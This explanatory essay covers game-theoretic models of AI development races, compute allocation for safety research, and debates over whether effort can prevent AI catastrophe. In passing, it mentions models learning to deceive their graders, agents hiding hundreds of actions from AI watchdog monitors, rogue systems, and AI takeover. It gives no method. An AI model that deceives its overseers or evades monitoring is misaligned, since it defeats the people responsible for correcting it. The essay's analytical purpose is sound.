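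Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

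The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, the least able team can match the most able one by dropping every precaution while its rival keeps them all.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, every team chooses

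s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that is above 1.

If five teams all start with complete safety, with μ at 1 and e at 0.5, a team that lowers its safety by one percentage point becomes about one point more likely to win. It values winning at 0.5 more than losing to a safe rival, so it gains half a point. The cut also adds a one-point chance of disaster, but only in the one race in five that the team would have won anyway, so it loses a fifth of a point. Since the gain exceeds the loss, the team cuts safety. The other teams reason the same way, and they stop only when safety has fallen to 40% and the chance of disaster is 60%.

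Each team's expected score, by its own scoring, is then 0.24, compared with 0.6 if all five had stayed safe. The teams may all know this and worry about it, but none can raise its expected score by becoming careful alone.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
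|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. Knowing more about the teams' abilities also makes it more likely, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader who sees a rival close behind. But going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, when ability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 4), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

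The harmful knowledge in this model is about teams' abilities, so the result is not an argument against having outside inspectors check safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, merge, or agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow.

In the model, concern about disaster changes a team's enmity, e, which depends on how bad disaster seems as well as on how the team feels about its rivals. Suppose a team still values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 0.5, but comes to see disaster as −4 instead of 0. The difference between winning and losing to a safe rival is then a tenth of the difference between success and disaster, so e falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If all five teams come to see disaster that way, they choose complete safety. Greater fear of a rival raises e, so it has the opposite effect.

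*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, much more bleakly, that players race however large the catastrophe is. The catastrophe in that model affects everyone, and a company that expects the same danger whoever goes first gains no safety by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, by contrast, a careful winner prevents the disaster. So worry restrains developers only if they believe their own restraint would make the world safer.

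Equally worried companies can also behave differently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or *pace*. When pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits for that research or its rival to catch up. Greater danger and faster safety progress both favour pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, though, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Amodei's and Altman's public calls to slow down might therefore matter, even though such calls are easy to make, if they made each company more confident that the other would hold back.

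### Who gives up the computing power

Gan's model of how a developer divides its computing power leaves out rivals and includes more detail on how safety work reduces the danger. In the model, risk builds up each month that AI stays at a given level of ability, and each step to a higher level adds further risk. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later risk by the same proportion, so knowledge gained earlier reduces risk for longer.

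The timing of safety work matters in Gan's model. In one of the best plans Gan tested, safety gets 26% of the computing power until AI is 30% of the way to its final level of ability, then goes back to 5%. That plan cuts the risk of losing control from 75% to 52%, while a constant share at the same cost to customers cuts it to 58%.

Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability research should give up the extra computing. Taking it from capability research slows AI progress and gives safety researchers more time, but the delay is small because computing power keeps growing. If capability research gets half its usual share, an 18-month transition takes about four months longer. The delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

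In Gan's model, the computing power should come from customers alone if they could use more than about 64% of the developer's total after the transition. If they could use less, they would lose little by waiting, so some should come from capability research too. The result also depends on how much computing power capability research uses at the start. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. With a research share that high, slowing capability research is the better choice in the model, however much computing power customers could use later.

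Slowing down can raise the risk in this model, because a longer transition gives dangerous systems more time to do harm. It lowers the risk only if researchers learn enough in the meantime. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, cutting the computing used for capability research without giving more to safety research would raise the risk.

The model optimistically assumes that a regulator can see how the developer uses its chips and can enforce the split, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and that the danger ends when AI reaches its final level. It represents competitors as a 12-month limit on delay. The 75% starting risk is also an assumption. If it is 25% instead, the best customer-funded plan lowers it to 14%.

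A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), includes rival developers in its model. Three competing developers complete the transition in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. If the risk at full speed is 75%, competition for commercial leadership accounts for an average of 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it accounts for an average of 44%. September's White House accord doesn't slow the race in this model because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

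AI developers would slow down if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because none could then get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team becomes more reckless when it knows a rival is close. Sharing every discovery would have a different effect, because it would remove the lead the teams are racing for. But it would also give the discoveries to criminals and hostile governments, so it is a risky way to end a race.

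### How concern can backfire

Some of the people most worried about AI have founded companies to build it. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. In an email that year, later released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. In the five-team example, adding the fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%.

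The founders usually reply that others would build AI anyway, and that a careful company can pay for safety research and set an example. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 made Google hurry out a competing chatbot, which is roughly the race OpenAI's founders had feared. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, but it has never done so. Founding OpenAI therefore probably sped up the race. Anthropic's effect is harder to judge because the race was already under way when the company was founded.

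Governments can react to a dangerous technology by trying to build it before a rival does. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in a letter drafted largely by Leo Szilard, who feared that Germany would build one. The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the American project continued after Germany surrendered. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful, yet the United States went on building many more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that similar fears could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

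Fear of nuclear weapons also led to restraint. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Both governments understood that a nuclear war would destroy the winner too. Warnings about AI are more likely to slow a race if leaders believe that losing control of AI would also destroy the winner. If leaders hear only that AI will be powerful, the warnings are more likely to speed the race up.

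Safety work can make people bolder. Cappelen and colleagues argue that developers who have a safe system will keep making it more powerful until it is no longer safe. The history of chatbots gives this some support. Paul Christiano and others developed a method of training models on human ratings of their behaviour, partly as alignment research, and it later made chatbots useful enough to sell widely.

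Economists have studied whether drivers respond to safety measures by taking more risks. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled the benefit. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt laws had saved lives, with no significant sign of more careless driving. AI developers may offset more of their safety gains than drivers do, because they compete with each other. Still, if safety work halves the chance that a new model causes a disaster, a company would have to release about twice as many models to cancel the gain.

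Preventing small accidents could also prevent a ban on AI. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety system stops it, so nobody feels the need to restrict AI, and in 2040 a stronger model gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They want safety advocates to be ready to use accidents to build support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should allow every accident. They also think the scenario gives some reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents over licensing models in advance.

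That seems a bad trade, because an accident would certainly have victims but might not lead to a ban. By their own account, a ban is most likely if the accident is large, AI clearly caused it, and developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. AI clearly caused the Hugging Face attack, but the attack was small and OpenAI treated the faults behind it as repairable. They also cite the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades. But orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, so the accident can't explain all of the decline.

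Emergency powers are also dangerous because a government that restricts everyone else's AI may keep the most capable systems for itself. *AI Survival Stories* includes the possibility that leaders ban further development to protect their own position. The worst precedent is the German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and remained in force until 1945. A milder one is the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979, which his successors renewed every year for more than four decades.

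Emergency measures often end, though sometimes late. Britain stopped rationing food in 1954, nine years after the war. Legislators can give a law an expiry date, let courts review how officials use it, and limit it to advanced chips and large training runs, which few citizens will ever own or carry out. These safeguards may be weaker against a government with very capable AI, since it would depend less on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Doing nothing could also concentrate power, but in the hands of a few companies.

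### Whether great effort is necessary

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity could avoid an AI takeover with little additional effort. He put the chance of avoiding one above 10% even if the field that works on misaligned AI had essentially no growth in size or influence and there were no very surprising discoveries.

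That still allows for a risk of nearly 90%, and Karnofsky wrote that he didn't want anyone to relax. He was arguing against people who think only a miracle can help. In his view, luck might be enough, and every improvement in research, security or regulation makes success more likely.

He divides the problem into two stages, the first of which is to build safe AI of roughly human ability. Training becomes dangerous when a model can score better by deceiving the people who grade it. If they grade accurately, it may learn to do what they want. Companies have ordinary reasons to grade well, such as avoiding lawsuits. They could also train "AI watchdogs" to look for danger in other systems, attack their own models to find flaws, and use what they can see of a model's internal activity when training it. None of these methods requires a breakthrough, though each might fail.

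In the second stage, people must stop others from releasing more dangerous systems. Karnofsky hopes that safe AIs will by then greatly outnumber unsafe ones. The safe AIs could find a cheap method of alignment that works for stronger models, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act, or fix security flaws faster than a rogue AI could exploit them.

He expected society's handling of AI risk to look like a "dumpster fire", but he thinks most successful projects look that way from close up, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. That comparison may be too reassuring, because health workers could fail in one district and try again, while an AI takeover might allow no second attempt.

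One of his conditions now looks less favourable than when he wrote. He was reassured that developers trained their best models mostly on existing text, with very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed that this would get worse. It did, and by 2026 OpenAI was planning reinforcement learning runs large enough to pause for safety reasons. OpenAI now uses something like his watchdogs, but outside evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from these watchdogs.

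Karnofsky considered three objections to his view: AI might jump far beyond human ability before anyone has safe systems to help, even human-level AI might need ambitious goals of its own, and a few rogue systems might do catastrophic damage however outnumbered they were. He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely. If each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was right. His route to success would then have a 22% chance, still above the 10% he claimed.

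A reader of Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* objected that people have rarely foreseen or controlled the long-term effects of a revolutionary technology, and gave social media as an example. The reader thought it far-fetched that AI would go well just by luck. Another was more hopeful, because language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text. A third replied that the hard part is making a model *care* about people's happiness, since a ruler can know what people want without being kind. Karnofsky argued only that success by luck was possible, not that it was likely, so his argument can't justify leaving effort at its present level.

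### Whether any effort is sufficient

People could also take AI risk very seriously and still fail to prevent catastrophe if alignment and oversight are too hard. Cappelen and colleagues point out that every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a person who must notice a problem or a switch that must work. Even a 0.1% chance each year that oversight fails disastrously adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. Each new AI ability may also bring a dangerous period before safeguards catch up.

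But the yearly risk could fall. Flying became much safer over several decades as engineers studied crashes, and people overseeing AI could also learn from failures, as long as those failures were small. A safeguard that wouldn't last a thousand years could still protect people long enough for them to find a better one.

A lack of time may be a more immediate problem than the need for perfection. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 70%, a fourteenfold increase, makes safety researchers learn only about 2.4 times as fast. If that is roughly right, a company that gets serious about safety a year before it builds superintelligence can't make up for lost time by spending more. Researchers may also be unable to test some solutions until dangerous systems exist.

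Someone who expects technical work to fail can still think effort matters, but would want most of it to go into stopping AI development. Suppose a scientific barrier, alignment and oversight each have a 10% chance of preventing catastrophe, whatever people do. A ban would then need a 93% chance of success to bring P(doom) down to 5%. It would also have to last, and enforcing it would become harder as computing gets cheaper. The ban could be temporary if researchers used the time to solve alignment, but nobody can say how many years they would need.
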